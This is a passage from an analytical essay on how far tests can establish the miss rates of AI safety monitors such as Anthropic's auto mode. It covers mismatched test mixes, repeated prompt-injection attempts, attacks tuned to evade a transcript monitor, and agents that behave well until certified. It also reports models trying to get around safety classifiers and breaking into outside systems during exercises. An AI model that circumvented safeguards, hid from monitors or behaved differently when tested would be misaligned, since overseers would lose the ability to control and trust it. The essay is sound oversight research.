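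These results show that the present problem is more basic than a shortage of tests, because the monitors miss too many dangerous actions. A monitor that misses several in a hundred would fail a 29,956-demand test within the first few dozen demands. We can't tell from these results how well future monitors will do, and newer versions have probably improved on some of them already.

### The comparison with a human approver

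Developers reply that a monitor shouldn't be judged against perfection, because the alternative is a person who has stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic made this argument in March, saying that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but arguably worse for those who carefully approve every action.

Evidence available by August showed that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object when a question seems worth their attention. Users started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed. In the study with paid testers, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same.

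The testers missed 86% of the commands and auto mode missed 11%, about an eighth as many. Even if auto mode encouraged people to give their agents more work, the agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions before they did as much harm as under the testers' review. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes, far too small an increase to cancel the benefit.

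The size of the advantage is less certain than these numbers suggest. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code or data of their own at risk, and may have been more careless than a developer would be with a company's database. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Auto mode also did better in a comparison from real use. Among sessions from May and June that a safety system flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a language model graded the harm.

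The reply is convincing for someone deciding whether to replace routine approval prompts with a monitor. It does not show whether an agent can safely work alone on a production database, because that depends on how many harmful actions the monitor allows, not on how many a tired person would have allowed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Those reviewers would add little protection unless they read far more carefully than the paid testers, who refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed.

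## When test cases differ from real use

In tests published about a month apart, auto mode missed 5.7% of one set of dangerous actions and 81% of another. Both figures can be right, because the tests used different cases. A test is evidence about real use only if its cases resemble those that occur in real use, and the lower the claimed miss rate, the more closely they must match.

### Musa's operational profile

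The usual way of describing real use, the operational profile, comes from John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) gives a method for finding out how customers use a system, so that developers can divide their effort among its functions accordingly. The profile lists every function with its probability of use. In an example from Musa (1999), 18% of a telephone service's operations are answered voice calls with no pager involved, 17% are unanswered ones, 15% are faxes, and other operations make up the rest. If a tester draws test operations in these proportions, the share that fails estimates the share that will fail for customers. Testing every function equally often would give a different failure rate from the one customers experience.

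For an AI monitor, kinds of dangerous action take the place of functions. If kind k makes up a share qₖ of real demands and the monitor misses a share mₖ of that kind, its miss rate in use is

R = q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + … = Σ qₖmₖ

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) uses the same sum to explain why two people running identical software can have different chances of seeing it fail. In one example it cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another, so its overall score could be anything in between, depending on the mix. Neural networks that sort inputs into categories have the same problem. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) points out that measuring accuracy on a test set assumes the set represents the operational profile.

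*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) discusses the part of IEC 61508 that deals with records of past operation, and says that the distributions of inputs in the old and new uses must be identical. For example, some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the supplier's records of past use usually won't include that combination. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally fail, even though the old and new uses match on every other input.

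### How far a mismatch can move the rate

Let pₖ be the share of kind k in the mix the tester draws from, and qₖ its share in real use. The *total variation distance* d between the two mixes is the sum of qₖ − pₖ over all kinds that are more common in real use than in the test mix. It is the share of the test mix that the tester would have to replace to match real use.

The real miss rate differs from the tested one by Σ (qₖ − pₖ)mₖ. Kinds that are rarer in use can only reduce this sum. Each of the others adds at most its whole excess, because the monitor can't miss more than 100% of a kind. So

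R_use ≤ R_test + d

The worst case is a monitor that misses only what the test under-represents. This could plausibly happen, because developers fix the misses that their tests reveal and may never learn of the others.

A claim of 1 in 100,000 therefore requires the two mixes to match to about that precision. Suppose a developer splits the 1 in 100,000 equally between the tested rate and the mismatch. The test then needs 599,145 demands without a miss, and d must be at most 1 in 200,000, or about three demands of the wrong kind in the whole test.

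Nobody could confirm such a match by comparing samples. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) gives the general rule that detecting a difference of d between two distributions can take a number of samples proportional to 1/d², even when there are only two possible outcomes. For a d of 1 in 200,000, that is on the order of 40 billion real demands. A more modest check would show that kinds of demand absent from the test make up less than 1 in 200,000 real demands. This would take about 600,000 real demands, which would take the example fleet 164 years to produce at 3,650 a year, and anyone who had collected that many could use them as the test.

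A milder bound applies if no kind of demand is more than M times as common in use as in the test. Then qₖ is at most Mpₖ for every kind, and

R_use ≤ M × R_test

If M is 2, the same 599,145 failure-free tests support a claim of 1 in 100,000 under this bound, even though d could be as large as 50%. If M is 10, the developer needs about 3 million tests for the same claim. An engineer who knows how customers use an agent might be able to defend a factor of two or ten for ordinary kinds of demand, but could never defend a match to within 1 in 200,000.

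The trouble lies in the words "no kind". If a kind of demand occurs in use but not in the test, no value of M is large enough. (An opponent who chooses the demands can also make any kind as common as they like.) The developer can set such kinds aside and assume the worst about them. If kinds that break the M limit make up a share s of real demands, then

R_use ≤ M × R_test + s

and s must itself be smaller than the target rate.

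### A missing kind of demand

Suppose a monitor passes 300,000 tests without a miss, enough to support a claimed miss rate of 1 in 100,000. The tests leave out a kind of demand that makes up 1 in 1,000 real demands, and the monitor misses 20% of that kind. Even if it never misses anything else, its miss rate in use is 0.001 × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000. That is 20 times the claimed rate and twice the looser target of 1 in 10,000.

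Running more tests from the same mix would not help. The monitor would pass 3 million of them, and the upper confidence bound would fall to 1 in a million while the real rate stayed at 2 in 10,000. If the tester had thought of the kind of case missing from the tests, 14 tests of it would have had a 96% chance of producing at least one miss. But it is hard to know that such a kind exists. In the example fleet it would turn up three or four times a year and cause a harm about every 16 months, so the company could run the monitor for a year without any sign of a problem.

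Anthropic's tests of its own models had a gap of this sort. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its permitted scope, though each feature sounds ordinary on its own. These tests examined the models' behaviour, not a monitor's, but someone writing test cases for a monitor could easily leave the same gap.

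### One monitor, several mixes

The ambiguous-request test by Ji and colleagues shows how strongly a measured rate depends on the mix of test cases. They wrote 32 requests for each of four types of administrative job, varying how vague the request was, how many items its wording could cover and how much damage a mistake could do. Fixed rules based on ticket numbers, owners and environments determined which items the agent was allowed to touch, so the reference answers did not depend on anyone's opinion of what the user meant. The test placed these items beside similar ones that were off limits.

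| Type of job | Dangerous actions | Missed by auto mode | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting stored files | 84 | 78 | 93% |
| Deleting code branches | 22 | 17 | 77% |
| Restarting services | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Cancelling computing jobs | 32 | 17 | 53% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81% |

The requests were evenly divided among the four types, but file deletion produced 59% of the dangerous actions and service restarts only 3%. A tester who copies the mix of user requests perfectly can still get the mix of dangerous actions wrong, because that mix also depends on what the agent attempts. A new version of the agent could therefore change the monitor's miss rate even if the users and the monitor stayed the same.

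The rates in the table let readers calculate the overall miss rate for a different mix of jobs. If each type of job had produced the same number of dangerous actions, auto mode would have missed 75% of them. Without the file deletions, it would have missed 64%. No mix of the four types could bring the rate below 53%, so a different mix cannot explain the gap between this test and the 17% that Anthropic measured on real overeager actions. Most of the gap must come from differences between the individual cases, such as how closely the forbidden items resembled the permitted ones.

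The share of dangerous actions that reached the classifier also depended on the mix of action types. Of the 84 dangerous file deletions, 49 never reached it, compared with 2 of the 58 dangerous actions of the other three types. Auto mode missed fewer dangerous actions on high-impact systems (75%) than on low-impact ones (88%), but its false alarm rate was nearly four times as high on high-impact systems (35% against 9%).

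A language model used the reference answers to judge whether each action was dangerous. A human reviewer agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled actions, and reversing the six disputed labels would lower the overall miss rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%. The larger uncertainty is how often real users make requests like these.

Anthropic later ran auto mode's classifier on the records of three incidents from exercises that had not used auto mode. It would have blocked 66%, 55% and 7% of the agents' actions. These percentages can't be turned into miss rates, because some of the actions were harmless and an agent blocked early would have gone on to do something else. Still, they varied widely even though the same outside company had built all the exercises and a tester might well have put them in a single category. A separate monitor that reviews records afterwards flagged only about 1% of actions in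 the incident where auto mode would have blocked 66%, though it flagged about half in another.

### Variation within a kind

The weighted sum assumes that the monitor misses a given kind of demand equally often in the test and in use. This assumption can be false even when the test contains each kind in the same proportion as real use, because people and agents can express the same demand in many ways. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted a language model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. As Zhao notes, this result doesn't show how often the bad formats occur in use. To test a monitor, a tester would need to know, for example, both how often agents delete files and how often they use each form of the command.

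The ratio bound holds only if M covers every variation that affects the monitor's decisions. Suppose a developer is right that no broad category of action is more than twice as common in use as in the test. If real agents often write a command in a form the test doesn't contain, the ratio for that form still has no limit.

One such variation is the length of the record a monitor has to read, and the evidence on its effect is mixed. Xu tested whether language models could tell when a reply to one customer had leaked another customer's data. In one version, the monitor saw two runs of the same request, each with different data for the other customer, and had a rule for comparing them. Xu scored monitors by averaging the share of leaks caught and the share of clean replies allowed, and the score was 90% on short exchanges. Xu then placed the exchanges inside records of agent work of 2 to 64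 turns. Between the shortest and longest records, the scores of two of the seven monitors fell by up to 39 percentage points, while the other five stayed level or gained up to 9. The average score over all seven declined smoothly, a pattern that none of the individual monitors followed. The results on short records gave no sign of which two would fail on long ones.

In another experiment, described in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), an agent trained to control how it writes its reasoning also carried out hidden side tasks. These were generally easier to detect in longer runs, perhaps because concealment is harder to keep up. Auto mode did equally well early and late in the sessions with paid testers. But when Anthropic had earlier added the monitored agent's messages and tool output to what the classifier reads, the classifier did worse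 on overeager actions. Anthropic suggests this was partly because a shorter record is easier to read.

There seems to be no general rule, so testers have to measure the effect for each monitor, on runs as long as those in real use. Those runs can be far longer than 64 turns. One run in Anthropic's incidents contained more than 2,000 actions.

### Testing on real traffic

Drawing test demands at random from real use gives the test the same mix of demands as real use, without anyone having to describe that mix. But collecting enough demands can take a long time. The example fleet would need 82 years to produce the 299,572 demands required for a claim of 1 in 100,000. A fleet 100 times as large would need about ten months, and even in that time the developer may replace both the agent and the monitor.

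Smaller samples can leave out whole kinds of demand. A kind that makes up 5.6% of real demands has a 5% chance of being absent from a random sample of 52, the number of real overeager actions in Anthropic's March test. Even in a full year of the fleet's demands, a kind that makes up 1 in 1,200 would have the same chance of being absent. If the monitor misses 20% of that kind, those misses add about 1 in 6,000 to its overall miss rate, which alone is enough to exceed the looser target. Using the full year's demands also assumes that someone has found all 3,650 dangerous actions among the year's 365 million.

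Zhao lists other gaps in records of real use. Important kinds of task may appear only a few times, privacy rules limit what a company can collect, and voluntary user feedback is not a random sample. A new product has no records. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) notes that market research and data on similar products can give a rough profile, but that it is difficult, if not impossible, to know the exact profile before release.

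### Stratified tests and reweighting

In a *stratified* test, the tester decides in advance how many demands of each kind to include, so that no known kind is absent by chance. Suppose a tester runs nₖ demands of each kind k and the monitor misses none. The results rule out, at 95% confidence, any set of miss rates for which Σ nₖmₖ is above about 3. The worst remaining possibility is that all the misses fall in the kind that the test covers most thinly relative to its share in use, so the upper bound on the overall miss rate is about

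3 × (the largest value of qₖ/nₖ)

If each kind of case has the same share of the tests as it has of real demands, the upper bound is the usual 3/n. The missing kind in the earlier example would have needed only about 300 of the 300,000 tests. Using many more would have weakened the overall claim. For example, if the tester had spent half of the tests on that kind, the other 99.9% of real demands would have had only 150,000 tests, and the upper bound would have doubled to about 1 in 50,000.

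Reweighting means recalculating the result when the developer learns that the real mix of cases differs from the planned one. It requires no new tests, but a failure-free test has no misses to reweight, so only the bound on the failure rate can change. That bound becomes M times as high if some kind of case turns out to be M times as common as planned. Reweighting also can't provide evidence about a kind of case that the tests left out.

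The weights are uncertain, and for rare kinds of demand that uncertainty can determine whether the monitor meets its target. Suppose a developer knows only that one kind makes up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of all demands, and tests show that the monitor misses 20% of it. That kind contributes between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 5,000 to the miss rate, so the monitor could be well within the 1 in 10,000 target or well outside it. Zhao suggests working with a set of plausible profiles when precise frequencies aren't defensible. A cautious developer would then base the claim on the worst profile in the set. This accounts for uncertainty about known kinds of demand, but not unknown ones. Anthropic, in its assessment of the incidents, calls it an open research problem to build evaluations that give a representative picture of how an AI system behaves in use.

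### Limiting where the monitor works

A developer can also restrict real use to match the test. Makers of self-driving cars do something similar when they define an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which the car may drive itself. Zhao adds that a reliability claim needs the probabilities of different situations within the domain, not just a list of them. A company might let a coding agent work unattended in only one project and give it no password for the production database. Dangerous actions on that database then become very unlikely, and the tester has fewer kinds of demand to cover.

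How well this works depends on what enforces the limit. Under the bound with s, a claim of 1 in 100,000 requires that fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands come from outside the tested domain, unless there is separate evidence that the monitor catches them. Withholding a password may keep outside demands that rare. A second classifier that decides whether a demand is familiar would have its own miss rate, and the developer would have to test it on unfamiliar demands, which nobody has a sample of.

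Restricting an agent to a narrow domain also sacrifices some of the benefit of making it general-purpose, and commercial pressure favors broader use. Zhao recommends specifying, for every reliability claim, the version and conditions it covers and which changes require a new assessment. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on three subscription plans, and noted that its published safety data were specifically for Claude Code. People use those apps for different work, so the dangerous actions will probably differ too, and the miss rates in those apps may be higher or lower than those measured on coding tasks.

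## Adversaries who adapt to the monitor

In the calculations so far, the mix of demands does not depend on what the monitor is good or bad at catching. A tester might get the mix wrong, and it can drift for other reasons. An adaptive adversary, a person or AI agent that chooses its actions based on how the monitor behaves, changes the mix because the monitor catches some things better than others.

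In the weighted sum Σ qₖmₖ, the adversary now chooses qₖ, the share of demands that are of kind k. It does best by using only the kind with the highest miss rate among those it knows about and can carry out. The sum then equals that miss rate.

Suppose a monitor catches every dangerous action except one odd kind, which it always misses and which makes up 1 in a million dangerous actions in ordinary use. This monitor has a 74% chance of getting through 299,572 test demands without a miss. Passing it would be correct for ordinary use, since its miss rate there is a tenth of the 1 in 100,000 target. But an adversary who discovers the odd kind can use it every time, and the monitor will then miss every attack. The miss rate therefore depends on the adversary's knowledge, skill and patience, and it can rise suddenly even if the monitor doesn't change. A tester can still measure the miss rate against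 a particular collection of attacks, but the monitor has no fixed miss rate against adversaries in general for the tester to estimate.

### Mistakes, attackers and evasive agents

How much adaptation matters depends on the source of the dangerous actions. An agent that makes honest mistakes, such as deleting the wrong branches, isn't trying to evade the monitor. The average miss rate is the right measure for such an agent, and the remaining problems are sample size and non-adversarial mismatch between tests and deployment.

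Even so, an honest agent may react to the monitor. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports that the model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions to finish some version of the user's request. This happened in less than 0.01% of the internal responses Anthropic monitored. In one case, an early version of the model was reacting to a false alarm. Whatever its motives, an agent that keeps trying alternatives until one gets through is searching for gaps in the monitor.

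Outside attackers deliberately search by trial and error for prompt injections that work, and they can share the ones they find. They usually can't see the monitor's decisions directly, though, and each attempt carries some risk of being noticed.

The hardest case is an agent that itself tries to evade the monitor. It may be at least as capable as the monitor, and it has more information about the task than any outsider. Developers also have no examples to test on, because they would presumably not release a new agent they had caught doing this.

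### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt gets past the monitor with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Miss rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
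| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a monitor misses 1 attack in 10,000, an attacker who needs only one success has an even chance of getting it within about 6,900 attempts. At a miss rate of 1 in 100,000, that takes about 69,000 attempts. A person typing would give up long before then, but a program might not, so limits on retries help. Auto mode, for example, has a limit of three refusals in a row. Three attempts would give the attacker a 0.03% chance of success at a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, but a 43% chance at the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured on real overeager actions.

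Real attempts are not independent, and published results on prompt injection show the difference this makes. The tests in the next table measured whether agents followed hidden instructions, not how well a monitor performed, but the arithmetic is the same. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from the Opus 5 system card. The last column gives the formula's result for the single-attempt success rate.

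| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Measured success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

The formula is always too pessimistic because attempts succeed easily in some situations and hardly ever in others. After many tries, the attacker has already succeeded in the easy situations and mostly keeps failing in the hard ones.

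That is reassuring only if the attacker can't choose the situation. In another of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts against Opus 5 in each of 14 computer-use scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), all in a single scenario. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%, so ten attempts would have had a 54% chance of at least one success, compared with 5% at the average rate. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed, which shows only that the success rate was below about 1.5%.

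A long run of failed attacks is also evidence only about similar attackers. Willison (2026) made this point about 6,000 failed injection attempts, which he said gave no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. If those attempts had been independent draws from a fixed population of attacks, they would have supported a success rate below 1 in 2,000, but the next attack may come from outside that population.

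The strongest recent result for auto mode has the same limitation. Anthropic ran professional testers' attacks in 129 browser environments, ten times in each. Without safeguards, about 406 of the 1,290 attempts (31.5%) succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8. With auto mode on, which in this product also checks incoming content, one succeeded. So roughly 1 in 400 of the attacks that would have worked still got through. The upper bound on that share is about 1.2% if all the attempts were independent, and about 6% if the ten attempts in each environment always gave the same result. Anthropic describes attackers refining their attacks by interacting with the model, but does not describe them doing so against auto mode. Effort spent on defeating the monitor itself can change the result a great deal.

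### One monitor, one set of tasks, many miss rates

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested a monitor that OpenAI had previously used in production. Griffin, Makins and colleagues reported the tests in November 2026 in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*. The monitor runs on GPT-5.4 and reads the whole transcript of an agent's work, including its reasoning, after the agent has finished. A miss is a transcript in which the agent achieves a harmful goal and the monitor does not flag it.

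In this kind of test, researchers pair an ordinary request with a harmful goal and have an agent pursue both. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published results from such tests in recent system cards. Griffin and colleagues kept the monitor and the 30 pairs of tasks the same and changed only how they prepared the attacks. They used four methods, three of which allowed for different amounts of effort. The main tests involved the configuration of cloud computing systems:

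| Preparation of the test attacks | Successful transcripts | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | about 142 | 0.2% | 0.0% to 1.2% |
| Taken from earlier research | about 135 | 0.5% | 0.0% to 1.9% |
| Method A, most effort | about 213 | 6.4% | 2.6% to 11.1% |
| Method B, least effort | about 149 | 5.1% | 1.7% to 9.6% |
| Method B, most effort | about 149 | 20.8% | 12.5% to 29.6% |
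| Method C, before any effort | 100 | 0.3% | 0.0% to 1.7% |
| Method C, best result | 100 | 23.0% | 10.8% to 36.8% |

The samples are too small to distinguish 20.8% from 23.0%, but sampling error can't explain the gap between 0.2% and either of them. On the safety integrity scale for rare demands, the same monitor would reach level 2 based on the first row and no level based on the last. The result for method C is somewhat less certain, because a language model judged whether the final transcripts would still have caused the harm, and nobody ran them to check.

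Griffin and colleagues write that they had little success for several weeks before they found three separate ways past the monitor. A team with a tighter deadline could honestly have reported a miss rate of 0.5% or less. Griffin's team also tuned its attacks only on substitutes for the monitor under test, so the miss rate could be higher than 23%.

Results for the individual goals make the monitor look weaker still. The monitor missed 74% of method C's transcripts for one harmful goal and almost none for three others. It missed none of method B's transcripts for the first goal, but 22% to 33% for each of the other three. If an adversary could use the better method for each of the five goals that the agent regularly achieved, the average miss rate would be about 42%. This figure is rough, because each result is based on 18 to 30 transcripts and picking the highest of several noisy results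 exaggerates the miss rate. An adversary who could also choose the goal would pick the one for which the monitor missed 74% of method C's transcripts.

On a second set of tasks, in software development, the attacks developed with methods A and B on the first set almost stopped working, with miss rates of at most 0.7%. Method C, which the researchers applied directly to the new tasks, still reached a miss rate of 16.2%. When the researchers gave the monitor's instructions to a smaller model, Qwen 3.8 27B, it missed 8.3% of even the simplest attacks on the software tasks, where GPT-5.4 had missed none.

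### An interval from zero to zero

The researchers report several of the software results for GPT-5.4 as a miss rate of 0.0% with a 95% interval of 0.0% to 0.0%. Taken literally, this means the monitor is certain to miss nothing. The researchers calculated their intervals with a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results and measures how much the miss rate varies between them. If the observed results contain no misses, every sample has a miss rate of zero, so the interval has no width.

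The rule for failure-free tests gives a more useful answer. With the simplest attacks, the agent achieved the harmful goal in 63% of 198 runs, or about 125 transcripts. The upper bound is therefore

1 − 0.05^(1/125) = 2.4%

or about 1 in 42. The transcripts also came from only three harmful goals. If results for the same goal had a correlation of 0.1, the 125 would be worth about 25 independent tests, and the bound would rise to about 11%.

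Even the corrected interval covers only one kind of uncertainty. The 2.4% upper bound applies to the simplest type of attack, and method C produced a miss rate of 16.2% on the same software tasks. A tester who used independent transcripts and correct statistics but tried only the simplest attacks would still have published an upper bound about one-seventh of the miss rate that a more determined tester found.

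### The argument that a test is harsh enough

Griffin and colleagues want to know the chance that, if a given agent were deployed, the monitor would fail to flag the transcript containing the agent's first dangerous action. Nobody can sample that transcript in advance, so every test attack is a substitute for it. They use the term *legitimacy argument* for an explicit reason to think that results on the test attacks are evidence about how the monitor would perform on the real transcript.

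A company that prefers the 0.2% figure has to argue that the simplest attacks resemble real danger more closely than the others do. If all its tests gave low figures, it has to argue that no other preparation would have produced a high one. The Institute's researchers would have been wrong if they had argued this during the weeks when they were making no progress.

The stand-ins differ from real cases in known ways. The agent produces them under abnormal conditions, in a simulated workplace, while pursuing a goal the tester chose. Traces of the test set-up can remain in the transcript, and the monitor often detects them, which makes it look better than it is. Other traces make it look worse than it is by leading it to judge the agent's behavior acceptable.

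In the cybersecurity incident where Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, the agent's reasoning repeated a sincere mistake about its situation, and the monitor accepted it. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the record, the same monitor flagged about 50%. As far as Griffin and colleagues know, no published test had produced a transcript like this. The agent was not an adversary, so good stand-ins are hard to find for honest mistakes too.

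The usual defence is that the tests are *conservative*. If the monitor does well when testers give the attacker every advantage, it should do at least as well in real use, and the extra harshness should make up for whatever the tests got wrong. Anthropic uses this reasoning for its injection tests, which it describes as assuming a "deliberately permissive threat model". In these tests, the attacker works directly on the test scenarios and gets many attempts, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the target and risks detection with every attempt.

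This is a reasonable defence, but Griffin and colleagues see two difficulties with it. First, a very harsh test tends to produce a high miss rate, which the developer can dismiss as unrealistic. That is hardly fair, since a low rate would have counted in the monitor's favour. Second, a milder test may not be conservative at all, because its peculiarities can push the miss rate in either direction, and testers discover some of them only afterwards.

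A test can also be harsh in one respect and lenient in another. In Anthropic's coding tests, the attacker had practised on the same scenarios, but on earlier models. In the Institute's study, the researchers worked hard on the attacks, but the agent was a weaker model than the monitor. Most leading companies run agents at least as capable as their monitors. Neither result is therefore a safe upper limit on how often a monitor would fail in use.

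Even if a legitimacy argument convinced everyone that some collection of attacks was harsher than anything the monitor would meet, the tester would still need 29,956 of them without a miss to support a claim of 1 in 10,000. The largest group in the table has about 213. Such tests can reject a claim much more easily. The 23% figure shows that this monitor often misses some transcripts, so a company that expects determined attackers can't rely on the 0.2% figure.

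### Behaving normally until the test is over

An evasive agent can also do nothing wrong while anyone is testing. Some carmakers' software worked this way, keeping emissions low in official tests and letting them rise on the road. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) calculates how much harm this allows.

The theorem concerns an assessor who tests a system and then either certifies it or does not. It assumes that

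- an inactive adversary looks exactly like a normal system in everything the assessor observes
- the adversary can tell when the system has been certified
- nobody can withdraw the certificate, and nobody inspects the system's later work
- the adversary can still act after certification.

Under these conditions, an adversary that waits for the certificate and then acts causes, on average, at least

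H(v − p)(1 − g)

more harmful events than a normal system would. Here H is the number of uninspected tasks that the certificate permits, v is the chance of a harmful event on each task while the adversary is active, and p is the same chance for a normal system. The assessor must certify a normal system with probability at least 1 − g, so g is the largest acceptable chance of turning a good system away.

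The proof relies on the waiting adversary and the normal system producing the same observations before certification. The assessor therefore certifies both with the same probability, which is at least 1 − g. After certification, each of the H tasks adds v − p harmful events on average.

Suppose a company assesses an agent and its monitor together and wants normal agents to pass 95% of the time, so g is 0.05. A pass allows 10,000 tasks without further checks. With a normal agent, harm gets past the monitor in 1 task in 100,000. An adversarial agent, once active, attempts something dangerous on every task and the monitor misses 1%. The bound is

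10,000 × (0.01 − 0.00001) × 0.95 ≈ 95

A normal agent would cause 0.1 harmful events over the same period. The formula does not include the length of the test, so the result is the same after 30 test tasks, 30,000 or 30 million. The company can reduce the figure by certifying fewer tasks at a time, limiting what the agent can do, or rejecting more good agents.

In most of the monitor tests described earlier, people supply the dangerous actions, so the results don't depend on the agent revealing how it would attack. But an adversary that knows of an attack the testers haven't thought of can still save it until the monitor is in use. The monitor's miss rate in use is then its miss rate on that attack, which the tests did not measure.

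Singh tried the strategy on AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes simulated banking tasks for AI agents. In each of 48 trials, the system behaved normally and received its certificate after at most 16 tasks. The trial then split into two continuations of four tasks, one with the adversary active and one without. Violations occurred in 96 of 192 tasks with the adversary active and in none of the 191 completed tasks without it. One task without it was unfinished. Counting that task as a violation, the active continuations averaged 1.98 more violations than the inactive ones, with a 95% interval of 1.67 to 2.29. This matches the formula (4 × 0.5), but only because v comes from the same data. The experiment does show that a working agent system can meet the theorem's conditions.

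The condition that seems easiest to prevent is the adversary knowing when the test has ended. Singh therefore ran a version in which a language model decided when to act and got a signal about whether the test was still running that was correct only 80% of the time. On average, the model put the chance that the test was over at 7% during the test and 74% afterwards. It caused 2.07 violations per eight uninspected tasks, compared with 1.41 when the signal was random. Some tasks had no usable outcome, which makes this difference less certain. Counting those tasks in the least favourable way cuts the difference from 0.67 to 0.28, with an interval that includes zero.

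Models may be able to recognize a test without any outside signal. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that this model could often distinguish evaluations from real use even when it did not mention the difference. That finding does not show that the model exploits the difference. Singh's adversary was a separate program with an explicit goal of causing violations, so the experiments are not evidence that today's agents behave this way on their own.

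The first condition, that the adversary match a normal system in everything the assessor sees, is the most demanding. An assessor who could examine a model's internal workings would see more, making the condition harder to meet. Nobody can yet examine them well enough to rule out a hidden strategy, but this is one of the few approaches that challenges the theorem's premises instead of adding more tests.

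### A certificate that someone can withdraw

A company can also change the other premise, that inspection stops after certification. Singh analyses a rule that continues to count harmful events then. After every task, the rule compares how well the record so far fits an acceptable rate of harm with how well it fits a range of higher rates. It permanently stops the agent once the higher rates fit 20 times better on average. A normal agent whose rate of harm never exceeds the acceptable rate has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever being stopped this way.

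Singh tested the rule in 48 matched runs of 24 banking tasks, with the acceptable rate set at 5%. The adversary was again a language model, and it had access to the exact rule and its current score. It caused 12.00 violations per run without the rule and 3.81 with it, and 45 of the 48 runs with the rule ended early. In 48 runs with no adversary, the rule never stopped the agent.

The drawback was that the agents did about half as much work, completing an average of 12.21 tasks per run instead of 24.00. Much of the fall in violations came from this reduction in work. Violations per task also fell, from 0.50 to 0.31, because the adversary held back to avoid losing its permission. The adversary also played imperfectly. Singh calculated that the best possible strategy would have produced 5.62 violations per run.

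The rule is more powerful when the acceptable rate is very low, because a single harmful event is then strong evidence that something is wrong. In the example of the 10,000 tasks, with an acceptable rate of 1 in 100,000, the rule would stop the agent by its fourth harmful event, whereas the irrevocable certificate allowed about 95. That is a large improvement for harms that a company can absorb or repair, such as a deleted branch that was backed up. The rule helps less if the first event is a leak of customer data, because it acts only after the harm.

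The rule also requires a trustworthy count of harmful events. In Singh's experiments, a program checked the simulated bank's records after every task and recorded each violation. In real use, the harmful events that matter here are the ones the monitor missed, so they can't be counted unless someone finds them by other means.

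## Counting missed actions in live use

A monitor's log records the actions it blocks, but it lists a missed action as approved, just like a harmless one. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement at AI companies, where human reviewers examine the activity that monitors flag. Reviewers find false alarms this way but not misses, because nobody asks them to read what the monitor approved.

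Some misses are much easier to notice than others. A colleague will probably look for a deleted branch within days, but a copied file is harder to notice because the original is still in place. A company that knows of no misses may have had none, or it may have had hundreds that left no visible damage.

The same problem affects counts of alerts. According to AINews, OpenAI's internal monitor reviewed tens of millions of records of coding agents at work in roughly its first five months. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level. If the monitor catches 90% of the most serious cases, zero alerts rule out two or more such cases at 95% confidence. If it catches 10%, there could have been up to 28 at the same confidence level. If it can't recognise them at all, the absence of alerts puts no limit on how many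 there were.

### Reading approved actions at random

The direct remedy is an audit, in which someone reads a random sample of the approved actions and looks for dangerous ones. In the fleet described earlier, 1 action in 100,000 is dangerous. If the monitor misses 10% of those, 1 action in a million is a miss. The formula for failure-free tests gives the number an auditor must read for a 95% chance of finding at least one:

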